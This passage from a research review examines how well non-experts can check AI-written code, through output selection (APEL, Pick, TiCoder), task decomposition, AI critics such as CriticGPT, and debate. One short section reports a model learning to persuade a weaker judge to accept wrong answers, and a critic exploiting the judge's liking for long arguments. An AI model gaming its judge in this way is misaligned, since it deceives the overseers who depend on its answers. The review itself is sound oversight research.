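If a second worker also votes for "Ben," the correct query's probability rises to about 0.98. If the second worker votes for "Alice and Ben" instead, the two votes cancel and the probability falls back to 0.40. Using probabilities lets the method tolerate mistakes. If one vote eliminated every query that disagreed with it, a single careless worker could permanently remove the correct one.

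The second vote is worth this much only if the two workers judged independently. Two people who misread the request in the same way will make the same mistake, but the calculation will count their votes as separate evidence.

In this example, a vote for "none of the above" doesn't affect which query the system picks, because workers are equally unlikely to choose it whichever query is correct. So even if every worker rejected both outputs, the system would keep the query it started with.

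### Finding a database worth asking about

A question is useful only if its answer could change the probabilities. For example, a table in which every first name is different would not help separate the two cat-and-dog queries.

APEL measures usefulness with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Entropy is 0 when one query is certain to be right and 1 when two queries are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by how likely it is:

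IG(i) = H(before) − E[H(after)]

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. The table with two Alices should reduce it to 0.54 on average, a gain of 0.43 bits. A worker who never made mistakes would provide all 0.97 bits.

The database also has to be small enough for a person to work out the answer. Zhong and colleagues set a limit of 30 records and searched for the most informative database within it, using a method they call "fuzz-then-drop":

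1. Generate many large random databases and keep the one with the highest expected information gain.
2. Delete 5% of its records at random. If this lowers the gain, try a different 5%, up to 20 times, and keep the best attempt.
3. Repeat the deletions, and note the most informative database seen with no more than 30 records.
4. Run the search three times and keep the best result, preferring a smaller database if there is a tie.
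5. Remove any tables and columns that none of the queries mention.

The method can miss the best database, and finding one could take several minutes of computing. The researchers prepared the databases for the human study in advance, using about 100 hours of processor time for 240 requests.

Random data also confused people. A generated table might put the United States in Asia, or leave people to find the highest value in an empty list. The researchers therefore copied values from real sample data where they could, and favored databases that gave non-empty outputs. They also avoided repeating values in columns where the sample data had no repeats. This last rule could keep the two Alices out of the table and hide the fault in the cat-and-dog query, so the search relaxes it if it cannot otherwise find an informative database.

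To test the search without human error, Zhong and colleagues simulated a worker who always answered correctly. They used about half of the development set of Spider, which pairs English requests with SQL queries written by experts, and treated the experts' queries as correct. Codex's most probable query was right 72% of the time. The simulated worker's answers raised this to 91%, close to the 94% of requests for which a correct query was among the candidates. The worker saw about ten records per request in total. With Spider's own sample databases, which averaged more than 33,000 records, accuracy reached only 86%, so a few well-chosen records can distinguish the queries better than a large ordinary database.

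### What the students achieved

The human study used 240 of these requests. The judges were 11 university students who had never used SQL. They watched a 12-minute video on how to read linked tables. For each question, they had four minutes to choose from up to six outputs and "none of the above." The interface highlighted matching values across tables so students could follow an ID number from one table to another.

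On average, 2.5 students judged each request, and each student answered 1.84 questions about it, using databases of about eight records. Each student earned $15 for every 30 requests, plus up to $10 for accuracy, so the labels cost between $1.25 and about $2.10 per request. The researchers did not test whether experts would have cost more.

The students picked the right answer 72% of the time. After the study, Zhong and colleagues estimated how reliable each student was and how hard each subject area was, based on how well the answers agreed with one another and with Codex. They then used these estimates to recalculate the probabilities. The table shows how often each method produced a correct query. The difficulty levels are Spider's, and the ceiling is how often a correct query was among the candidates.

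| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Codex with one student | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| APEL with all the students | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Original expert queries | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Ceiling | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The fair baseline for the students is Codex alone, since anyone can accept a model's first choice without looking at it. Codex's first choice was wrong 41% of the time. The students' answers reduced this by a statistically significant amount, but 25% of the final queries were still wrong.

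The students helped most on hard requests, where accuracy rose by 30 points. Easy requests left less room for improvement, and relying on a single student's answers made the results slightly worse. With only one student, each answer eliminated every query that disagreed with it, so a mistake could remove a query that Codex had already got right. The combined method avoided this by weighing several people's answers. On extra hard requests, Codex often failed to propose a correct query.

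Wrong answers probably account for most of the remaining shortfall. The students closed 16 percentage points of the 29-point gap between Codex and the ceiling, while the simulated worker closed 19 of 22. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests and standards of correctness.

Some mistakes came from arithmetic. One question required adding 170,115 and 50,456, and another might require averaging eight nine-digit numbers. The search measured effort only by the number of records, so it treated a database with eight such numbers as no harder to judge than one with eight names. A better measure would probably raise the students' accuracy without teaching them any SQL.

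Other mistakes came from vague requests, such as "Count the number of friends Kyle has" when the database contained two Kyles. Some students spent a long time guessing at the intended meaning. Careless reading was also a problem, and the training video warned that people commonly overlook the word "no" in requests such as "battles with no ships lost." Several students found the work boring and did not want to do it again.

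Their training helped with the cat-and-dog query because the video included a warning that two people with the same name should count as different people. An untrained worker might treat the two Alices as one student, so the study doesn't show that people would avoid this mistake without the warning.

### Matching the experts

The students' 75% is the same as the accuracy of the expert queries in Spider, but the experts had the harder task of writing their queries from scratch, while the students chose between queries that Codex had written. The Spider team had also favored short, plausible queries because those were easier for the systems of the time to learn. Experts trying to handle every unusual case would probably have done better.

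The errors in the experts' queries were often ones a layperson could notice in a small example. One query for "Who is the youngest person?" returned a single name even when two people tied for youngest. Another, meant to list singers with the number of concerts each had given, left out those who had given none. A third looked for countries whose form of government was "Republic" and missed those listed as "Federal Republic."

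Two of the researchers used APEL's own interface to decide which expert queries were wrong. They answered the same kind of question as the students, settled disagreements by discussion, and corrected 61 of the 240 queries. They kept the original query when a request was ambiguous and recorded a reason for each correction. The lead contact for Spider endorsed the changes. But the researchers and the students could both have missed a fault that never appeared in the databases on screen, and the study would then have counted the query as correct.

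The students also received hints about the expert queries. If a student's last answer on a request disagreed with the expert query's output, the interface prompted them to explain why they had not chosen that output. These prompts may have taught them how the experts tended to interpret requests. The hints could have hurt as well as helped, since a quarter of the expert queries were wrong.

An independent audit gives some support for the corrected standard. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 errors in the 1,034 requests of Spider's development set. If no request had more than one error, 24% of requests were affected, close to the 25% that Zhong and colleagues corrected. The audits' criteria differ, however, because *GBV-SQL* also counts faults in the English requests.

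Reported error rates are even higher in newer collections. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that SQL experts working with an AI reviewer found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. These rates count ambiguous requests as errors, so they are not directly comparable with the 25%, but they suggest that doing as well as the queries in a published collection is a low standard.

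### What choosing by output leaves out

For 12% of the requests, none of the candidates was correct. A student could choose "none of the above," but APEL always kept its most probable query in the end. Someone using APEL to check a query would want it to report when it had found nothing suitable.

Outputs also show only part of what matters about a program. APEL can't distinguish between two queries that always return the same table, even if one takes a second and the other an hour, or if one is easy for a colleague to modify and the other isn't. Checking outputs may be enough for a query that only reads data, but not for something like the payroll script that copied payslips into a shared folder.

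Codex is now obsolete, and a better model would change the odds. Suppose a model gives the correct query a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. Under the same assumptions as before, one mistaken vote lowers the correct query to 0.53, so it still ranks first, but two lower it to 0.12. A good starting guess therefore protects against a worker's occasional error. But if the model repeatedly writes the same wrong query, that query starts with a high probability, and workers need more correct votes to reject it.

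Later studies of AI-written SQL have mostly tested people who know the language. In *PleaSQLarify* (2026), 12 computer science graduate students and professionals, all with basic SQL knowledge, tested a tool for narrowing down candidate queries. Half of the 16 people in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) had used SQL for less than a year, but the researchers recruited through professional contacts and a mailing list for database practitioners. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) had 20 participants who knew SQL and explicitly makes no claim about people who cannot read or write it. None of the three can show how APEL's students would have done with a current model.

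### The same idea with Python programmers

TiCoder applies a similar method to Python. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested it on 15 programmers, who were Microsoft staff and doctoral students. Eleven had used Python for more than five years, three for three to five years, and one for one to two years. The tasks were short exercises designed for beginners. Most participants could probably have written the programs themselves, so they don't count as non-experts in the sense used here.

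No general tool can find an input that distinguishes any two Python programs, so TiCoder has a language model write test cases. It runs them on the candidate programs and first shows the user the test that comes closest to dividing the candidates in half, so that either answer eliminates about half of them. Some tests are useless because the request doesn't specify the correct output, such as the ratio of zeros to other numbers in an empty list.

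Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five programs, four of which contained errors that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had produced. One assistant showed all five programs. The second presented two test cases with outputs and asked whether each output was right. The third showed only the inputs and asked for the outputs. The participants then chose from the programs that remained.

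| Assistant | Average correctness | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Asks whether an output is right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Asks for the right output | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. The differences in time were not, although participants reported less mental effort with both kinds of test. The conditions favored TiCoder, because the researchers had chosen tests that would remove one or two wrong programs if the participant answered correctly.

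One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output said 3. Even experienced programmers can miss an unusual case when they have to work out the answer, yet recognize the correct answer when they see it.

Fakhoury and colleagues point out that the participants might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. But they weren't simply agreeing with everything, since in another task, where both proposed outputs were wrong, everyone rejected them.

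A mistake does more harm in TiCoder than in APEL. TiCoder removes every program that disagrees with an answer, so one wrong answer removes all the correct programs. Someone who answered 3 could then succeed only by reporting that none of the remaining programs was right. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question.

They also ran TiCoder on 427 short Python exercises with a simulated user who never made mistakes. With a Codex model, one yes-or-no answer raised the share of exercises whose top-ranked program was correct from 48% to 68%. With GPT-4-turbo, a later and stronger model, the share rose from 70% to 81%. The gain in percentage points was smaller, but in both cases the answer removed more than a third of the errors. A real user would sometimes answer wrongly, and with a better model, a wrong answer can eliminate more correct programs.

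### Judging strings, requests and lights

A date or a phone number is much easier to judge than a table, which can be hard even when it is small because the reader may have to combine several columns. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents Pick, a tool for regular expressions and two other formal languages in which a computer can find exactly where two candidates differ.

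Pick shows the user two strings at a time, chosen because some candidate patterns match them and others don't. The user accepts or rejects each string, or says they are unsure. Pick eliminates a pattern once it conflicts with two of the user's answers. If it eliminates every pattern, Pick reports that none fits, which APEL cannot do.

Prasad and colleagues compared three groups of 50 crowd workers. Everyone had to report some programming experience, although nine people in one group had never used regular expressions. The first group chose directly from a list of four patterns. The other two judged strings, one with the patterns visible and one without. The table shows the share of people who reached the right result.

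| Task | Chose from the patterns | Judged strings, patterns visible | Judged strings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with a b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Valid 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Judging strings helped significantly on the first and third tasks, and on times when the patterns were hidden. Showing the patterns made no significant difference on any task. Experience with regular expressions also did little to help people who chose from the list. None of the 13 people in that group who used them regularly got both the first and third tasks right.

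In the date task, all four patterns were wrong, so the right response was to reject them all. The most popular choice among people who read the patterns accepts 04/31/2024 and rejects 01/31/2024. The fault is easy to miss in the pattern itself, which is a long line of brackets and digits. But anyone who knows that April has 30 days can tell that 04/31/2024 should be rejected, even if they can't read the pattern.

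Some of the 70% success rate on the date task may come from participants who rejected too many strings. In early trials, Pick removed a pattern after a single disagreement, and many participants eliminated every pattern even when one was correct. Requiring two disagreements made this less common. A participant who still rejected too many strings would pass the date task but fail the other three.

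Prasad and colleagues found the same tendency in a second study, on rules for who may read or change a document. Between 60% and 70% of the people who judged individual requests ended up with the correct set of rules, compared with 40% to 46% of those who chose from a list. But people using Pick were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate. They would have to ask for new rules, which is safer than adopting wrong ones, but some of the rules they rejected were correct.

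Program size matters less for access rules than for SQL, because each question is still about whether one person may do one thing to one document, however long the rules become. Prasad and colleagues argue that a SQL user has to check a query's output against the tables it came from, which becomes harder as the query and the tables grow.

Their third study comes closest to comparing checking with writing. It used linear temporal logic, a notation for stating how a system should behave over time, for example that whenever a red light is on, a blue light must be on then or later. In two earlier studies, people trained in the notation had written formulas for such statements. Prasad and colleagues gave those formulas, including the correct ones, to Pick as candidates. They recruited 50 crowd workers, who did not need to know temporal logic. The workers saw pictures of lights going on and off,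 but not the formulas, and decided which sequences fit the statement.

Over three problems, the crowd workers reached the correct formula 56% of the time. The trained people had written a correct one 43% of the time in one study and 44% in the other. Most of the difference came from one problem, where red had to be on exactly once, and the other two showed no significant difference. The workers all had some experience of programming and Boolean logic (the logic of "and," "or" and "not"). They also had an advantage over the trained people because their candidates already included a correct formula.

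## How much does AI help improve non-experts' checking and repair of code?

With output selection, people only had to say which output was right, not find or repair the fault in a program. Decomposition, critique and debate could help with those harder tasks, and researchers have tried all three on code. But participants in the decomposition and critique studies could already program, and the judges in the code debates were AI models.

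### Repairing a program in parts

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran what is probably the closest human test of amplification on code. GPT-4 wrote programs for competition problems, which are short puzzles with exact rules. In one, two pirates empty n numbered chests of coins. In each move, a pirate chooses a whole number x, with 2x + 1 no larger than n, and takes a coin from each of the chests x, 2x and 2x + 1. The program must find the smallest number of moves that empties every chest.

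When a program failed, GPT-4 rewrote it as several named pieces, each with a description of what it does, and a person tried to repair it. In the pirate problem, one piece might check whether any series of moves can empty the chests. If n is even, no series can, because no move reaches the last chest. Someone looking for the fault could check this piece without understanding the rest of the program.

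Unlike in amplification, the AI decided how to divide the task, which spares the person that step.

There are many ways to divide a program, and some make it harder to follow. Wen and colleagues therefore score each division by its assistive value:

η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

A is the divided program, Aₜ is the person's version of it after working for time t, eval is the share of tests that this version passes, and T is the time allowed. The assistive value is the area under a graph of the pass rate over time, so it is higher when people repair the program sooner.

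Suppose someone has 30 minutes to repair a program that passes 20% of its tests. If they get it to 100% after 10 minutes, the assistive value is 0.2 × 10 + 1 × 20, or 22. If they take 25 minutes, it is 10. Someone who reaches 60% after 5 minutes and makes no more progress scores 16, which is higher than the score for the complete repair that took 25 minutes. A high assistive value therefore doesn't guarantee a correct program. For something like a payroll script, it matters more whether the program ends up passing every test.

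To learn which divisions help, the researchers had people repair different versions of the same program and then say what had helped or hindered them. They chose five pairs of versions in which one had a much higher assistive value and the comments explained why. GPT-4 received these pairs as examples and handled each new program in three steps:

1. **Critique.** It predicts what a person would find unhelpful about a division.
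2. **Refine.** It rewrites the division to deal with the criticism.
3. **Rank.** It compares the rewritten versions and picks the one with the highest predicted assistive value.

The divided program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases. If it didn't, the system tried again up to eight times, then used the original if every attempt failed. This kept GPT-4 from repairing the program while dividing it, so the person still had to find the fault.

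### What the help was worth

In the study, 30 Python programmers spent a total of 177 hours working on incorrect programs that GPT-4 had written for a set of 30 problems. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medalists in national or international programming olympiads. The other 19, labeled non-experts, could solve medium LeetCode problems but rarely hard ones. The table shows how often the repaired programs passed every test.

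| Group | Original program | Program divided by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% |

Non-experts with AI help did slightly better than experts without it. The help therefore closed the whole gap if the standard is an unassisted expert, as it is in most sandwiching experiments. But both groups gained 33.3 percentage points from the help, so the experts stayed 26.7 points ahead. An employer who gave everyone the same tool would still get better repairs from the experts.

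The help also cut the time non-experts needed to reach an average of 68% of tests passed from 40 minutes to 12. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems, which took non-experts more than 40 minutes, with very little on problems that took less than 25. These times are best treated as approximate, because the instructions set a 30-minute limit but the results describe repairs of more than an hour.

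Some of the help came from separating unusual cases from the main logic, as in the pirate example. The names of the pieces could also reveal a mistake. In one puzzle, doors affect one another, and GPT-4's divided program had pieces called "toggle_doors" and "toggle_single_door". These names suggested that the program handled each door separately, which was the mistake. Someone who knew the puzzle but no Python might notice that too, although the study included no such people.

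Programmers were poor judges of which way of dividing a program into pieces would help them repair it. When they compared two divisions without repairing either program, the majority vote of three programmers picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing examples from real repairs, and 66.7% without them. Choosing by a standard measure of code complexity was right 48.4% of the time. Making every condition and loop a separate piece produced the least complex pieces but did not help people much. Designers of tools for non-experts should therefore measure whether a tool improves users' work, because asking users which version looks clearer may not show which one helps.

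Unlike most overseers, the participants could submit a repaired program and see how it scored on hidden tests, and they stopped once it passed them all. The tests were their test oracle, so they never had to decide for themselves whether a program was good enough. They also knew their job was to debug, and every program they received was faulty. The study therefore measures repair but gives no catch rate or over-rejection rate.

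The 19 non-experts were what this report calls weak programmers. Without help, they could repair three in ten of the programs. An untrained crowd worker would probably repair almost none, however well the AI named the pieces, because fixing a piece still means writing Python. Wen and colleagues leave novices and non-programmers to future work. They also did not test decomposition on collections of subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and these errors matter most to someone without a test oracle.

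In a smaller comparison in the same paper, people worked on 18 problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. They produced better programs, and did so faster, by repairing its attempt than by starting from scratch, so even a faulty program is a useful start for people who can program. On ten problems that GPT-4 had solved, non-experts wrote a correct program every time too, but took an average of 24.8 minutes.

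Wen and colleagues also had AI models judge the divided programs. On one collection of problems, the division raised GPT-4's accuracy in judging its own programs from 10.2% to 42.9%, which is still below the 50% that random guessing would average. On another collection, its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 62.5%.

### Having an AI point out the fault

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code and tested it with people. The model is now obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because it shows what people did with the criticism.

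CriticGPT's training data came from contractors who also rated ChatGPT's answers. They inserted subtle faults into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each fault as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose faults that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

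One request was for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, so it would also accept a file in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-private". CriticGPT's criticism identified this flaw. A non-expert who reads it can create such a folder and see whether the program opens a file in it.

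CriticGPT also flagged the program for printing too much information when an error occurred. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of the other issues it flagged. A non-expert could confirm that the program prints this information, but would struggle to tell whether it matters.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted faults than contractors working alone. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer faults mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular Python libraries or because the faults were hard to find.

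The researchers also used faults that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that an earlier contractor had noticed. Other contractors compared critiques of these programs without knowing who had written each critique. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unassisted contractor's 62.8% of the time. They preferred a critique by a contractor who had worked from CriticGPT's draft to an unassisted contractor's 60.4% of the time, so adding a person did not make the critiques more popular.

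Contractors did help by removing problems that CriticGPT had invented. They often deleted some of its comments but seldom added their own. The critiques they wrote with CriticGPT contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of contractors working alone. Someone who can't program would find it harder to know which comments to delete. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that even some of the company's trainers made mistakes in their ratings after seeing an invented problem.

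A critic that makes more claims catches more real faults but also reports more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favoring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance was best. Longer critiques probably raise both the catch rate and the over-rejection rate, but the study cannot show by how much, because every program in these comparisons had a known fault.

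An experiment in the paper's appendix comes much closer to the overseer's job. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs for the same competition problem was correct. One program had passed its tests and the other had failed, but the contractors could not run either. Critiques of both programs did not significantly help them. So the critic could improve a contractor's list of faults without improving the contractor's choice between two programs.

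McAleese and colleagues suspect that the task put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had to sample ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to these hard problems but gave the critic far less computation to find the faults. They expected a more capable critic to do better, and today's models are far more capable. Letting contractors run the code would probably also help, since they could then test a claimed fault.

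OpenAI later built a reviewer that can run code and look through all the files in a project. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, both abilities helped it find more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms. They chose to let it miss some faults so that developers would trust the comments it did make. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

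P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being correct. A correct comment saves an hour of work, and a false alarm wastes 20 minutes on top of the time needed to check it. An engineer who can check the comment in 5 minutes saves an average of 15 minutes (30 − 5 − 10). An accountant who needs 40 minutes loses an average of 20 (30 − 40 − 10 = −20) and would be better off not seeing it. A reviewer for non-experts would therefore have to be right more often, or supply a test that anyone can run in a few minutes.

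Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that about half the comments were useful, although a developer can act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. These developers were professional engineers using the reviewer in their daily work, and there was no comparison group without it. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. This risk is probably greater for a non-expert, who may have no other way of checking the code.

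### Debates about code with AI judges

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 competition programming problems. A stronger model wrote a solution and defended it, a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its solution and no critic responds. They repeated the experiment on 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

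They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct programs and one for wrong programs. The F1 score for wrong programs combines the share of rejected programs that were wrong with the share of wrong programs that were rejected. The score for correct programs is calculated the same way from the programs the judge accepted. The overseer from the first section, who caught 70% of wrong programs and rejected 20% of correct ones, has an F1 score of 80% for correct programs and 70% for wrong ones, so their macro-F1 is 75%. Someone who accepted all 100 programs would be right 60% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

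The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy, in percentage points, and how many of the problems the judge could solve by itself.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Judge's own solve rate | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
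| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |

Debate therefore helped only one of the three judges of code. With a simpler prompt, that judge did better under consultancy, and its gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, the figure Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable. The gain remained when a second consultant was added, so extra computation alone does not explain it.

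The three judges that benefited from debate accepted a smaller share of the wrong solutions, a drop of 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while rejecting about as many correct ones as before.

The other two judges checked less once a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues read a sample of correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had worked through the solution itself. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 67% to 82% of cases in the two forms of consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% in the two forms of debate, where it mostly summarized what the debaters had said. An accountant might do the same, since summarizing an argument about code is much easier than testing it.

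The results from the models that judged code are also weak evidence about non-experts, because those models could have solved more than half of the problems themselves. The two models that judged logic puzzles are more like non-experts because they could solve far fewer of the puzzles, and debate helped both of them. But with only five pairs of models, it's hard to tell whether debate helped them because of the type of task, the gap in ability, or the particular models.

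In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a critic to debate the model largely prevented this and raised its best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the checker.

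The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. Without a length limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate. Limiting each criticism to 150 words solved the problem, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this can keep a critic from explaining a subtle fault. People may be less impressed by length than this judge was, but a non-expert who can't follow a long technical objection may also assume it has some merit.

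### Debates with human judges

The latest experiments with people concern subjects other than code. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. In the basic debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief about the topic.

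Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. But almost 9 of the 16 points gained with debate could have come from people dropping their mistaken beliefs and guessing between the two statements, which would give 50% accuracy.

When the researchers combined several people's answers, weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate, 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all answers. An overseer might therefore accept a program only when they are confident after the debate and ask an expert about the rest.

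The AI judges in the same study behaved differently. When Carro and colleagues gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. This is a reason to be cautious about the results on code, because an AI judge's response to a debate may be a poor guide to how a person would respond.

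*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. They were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, whether they began with mainstream or skeptical views about the disease.

Two searches for work since 2025 found no debate or critique experiment in which people judged code. The searches did not cover trials of code review in companies, so such an experiment may exist. Its results are hard to predict, because people can settle many disputes about code by running it but may not know the technical terms.

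### Comparing the measured gains

The table lists these results alongside Zhong and colleagues' study of output selection. The comparisons differ from row to row, so the sizes of the gains do not show which method is best.

| Kind of help | Who used it | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output selection | 11 students who had never used SQL | Choosing database queries | Accepting the AI's first choice | Correct queries rose from 59% to 75% |
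| Decomposition | 19 weak programmers | Repairing faulty competition programs | The same kind of program, undivided | Complete repairs rose from 30.0% to 63.3% |
| Critique | Contractors with a median of five years' Python | Writing reviews of ChatGPT's code | Contractors without help | Other contractors preferred the assisted review 60.4% of the time |
| Critique | Contractors from the same pool | Choosing the correct one of two competition programs | No critique | No significant gain |
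| Debate | Three AI models | Judging competition programs | One AI defending its program | A significant gain for one model |
| Debate | Crowd workers | Choosing between statements about science and technology | Their own answers before the debate | Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% |

Only the first row shows people who could not write the programs doing better on code. They also had the least to do there, since the system chose the test and they picked an output. Decomposition produced a larger gain, but it started from programs that were all wrong, so accepting the AI's first attempt would have scored zero. Its participants also had hidden tests that showed when they had succeeded, which Zhong's students did not.

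The two rows on critique are the most useful warning for anyone building such a tool. Both involve the same kind of contractors and similar critics, but their results differ. A company that measured only whether people wrote better reviews would conclude that its critic worked. But a non-expert has to decide whether to use the program, and on the competition problems the critic made no clear difference to that decision.

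## Does checking stay easier when the task needs domain knowledge?

Few of the experiments so far required domain knowledge, and judging the cat-and-dog query requires none. A payroll script, by contrast, depends on tax rules, and a sales forecast depends on statistics and customer behavior.

An overseer may know the field but not programming, programming but not the field, or neither. A software engineer who has never run a payroll is a non-expert too, because they could write a payroll script but probably not a correct one. None of the three views comes with explicit predictions for these cases, but they seem to imply the following:

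| Overseer | If checking is easier than writing | If checking takes the same knowledge | If AI help is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows payroll, cannot program | Accepts or rejects correctly whenever they can recognize the right pay | Notices a missing payroll rule but not a software fault | Does well once the AI explains the code in plain English |
| Can program, doesn't know payroll | Does well with test cases from someone who knows payroll | Notices a software fault but not a wrong payroll rule | Does well once the AI explains the rules |
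| Has neither kind of knowledge | Succeeds only if the request itself makes the right output clear | Misses both kinds of fault | Does well only if the AI reduces each dispute to a question anyone can answer |

### Marketing professionals and sales analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who knew marketing but could not program. They recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. All ten worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data for decisions at least once a month. None had professional experience in programming or data science.

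Each participant judged eight analyses of the same data, 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for a hypothetical TV company. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote code for each analysis, retrying until the code ran without errors, then explained its methods and results in English. Participants saw the explanation but not the code. Virk and Liu edited the explanations where necessary so that they described the code accurately and a layperson could follow them.

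Every analysis had at least one flaw. Virk and Liu call a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead to a poor decision, and they list one example for each task:

| Task | Example of a flaw | Knowledge involved | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that help predict sales | Leaves out the delayed effect of marketing | Technical and domain | No |
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Gives an error figure that is hard to interpret | Technical, or neither kind | Yes |
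| Find the settings that maximize sales | Also "optimizes" how often people see competitors' content online | Domain | Yes |
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Technical, or neither kind | Yes |
| Explain why similar marketing led to different sales | Mentions outside factors but doesn't discuss any, such as holidays | Technical and domain | No |
| Find what drives sales growth over several weeks | Compares sales with the same week's marketing instead of earlier weeks' | Technical | Yes |
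| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Domain | No |
| Estimate the effect of discounts | Assumes that each extra discount helps as much as the last | Technical and domain | Yes |

Only one of these eight flaws is purely technical. Anyone can see that a test of one price doesn't cover a range of prices, and a marketer should know that a company can't set its competitors' advertising.

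The study's setup encouraged participants to be suspicious of the AI's work. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI's methods or results often contain mistakes. Participants first had to restate the methods in their own words, and the three best performers received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

Even so, participants did not detect any flaw consistently, and every participant missed some safety-critical flaws. Together they named 79 flaws, about one for each analysis they read, and many of these came from a single person. Most overlooked the missing holidays in the analysis of sales peaks. Nobody named the variables the AI should have added in the first task, which fits Panko's finding that people checking spreadsheets rarely notice omissions.

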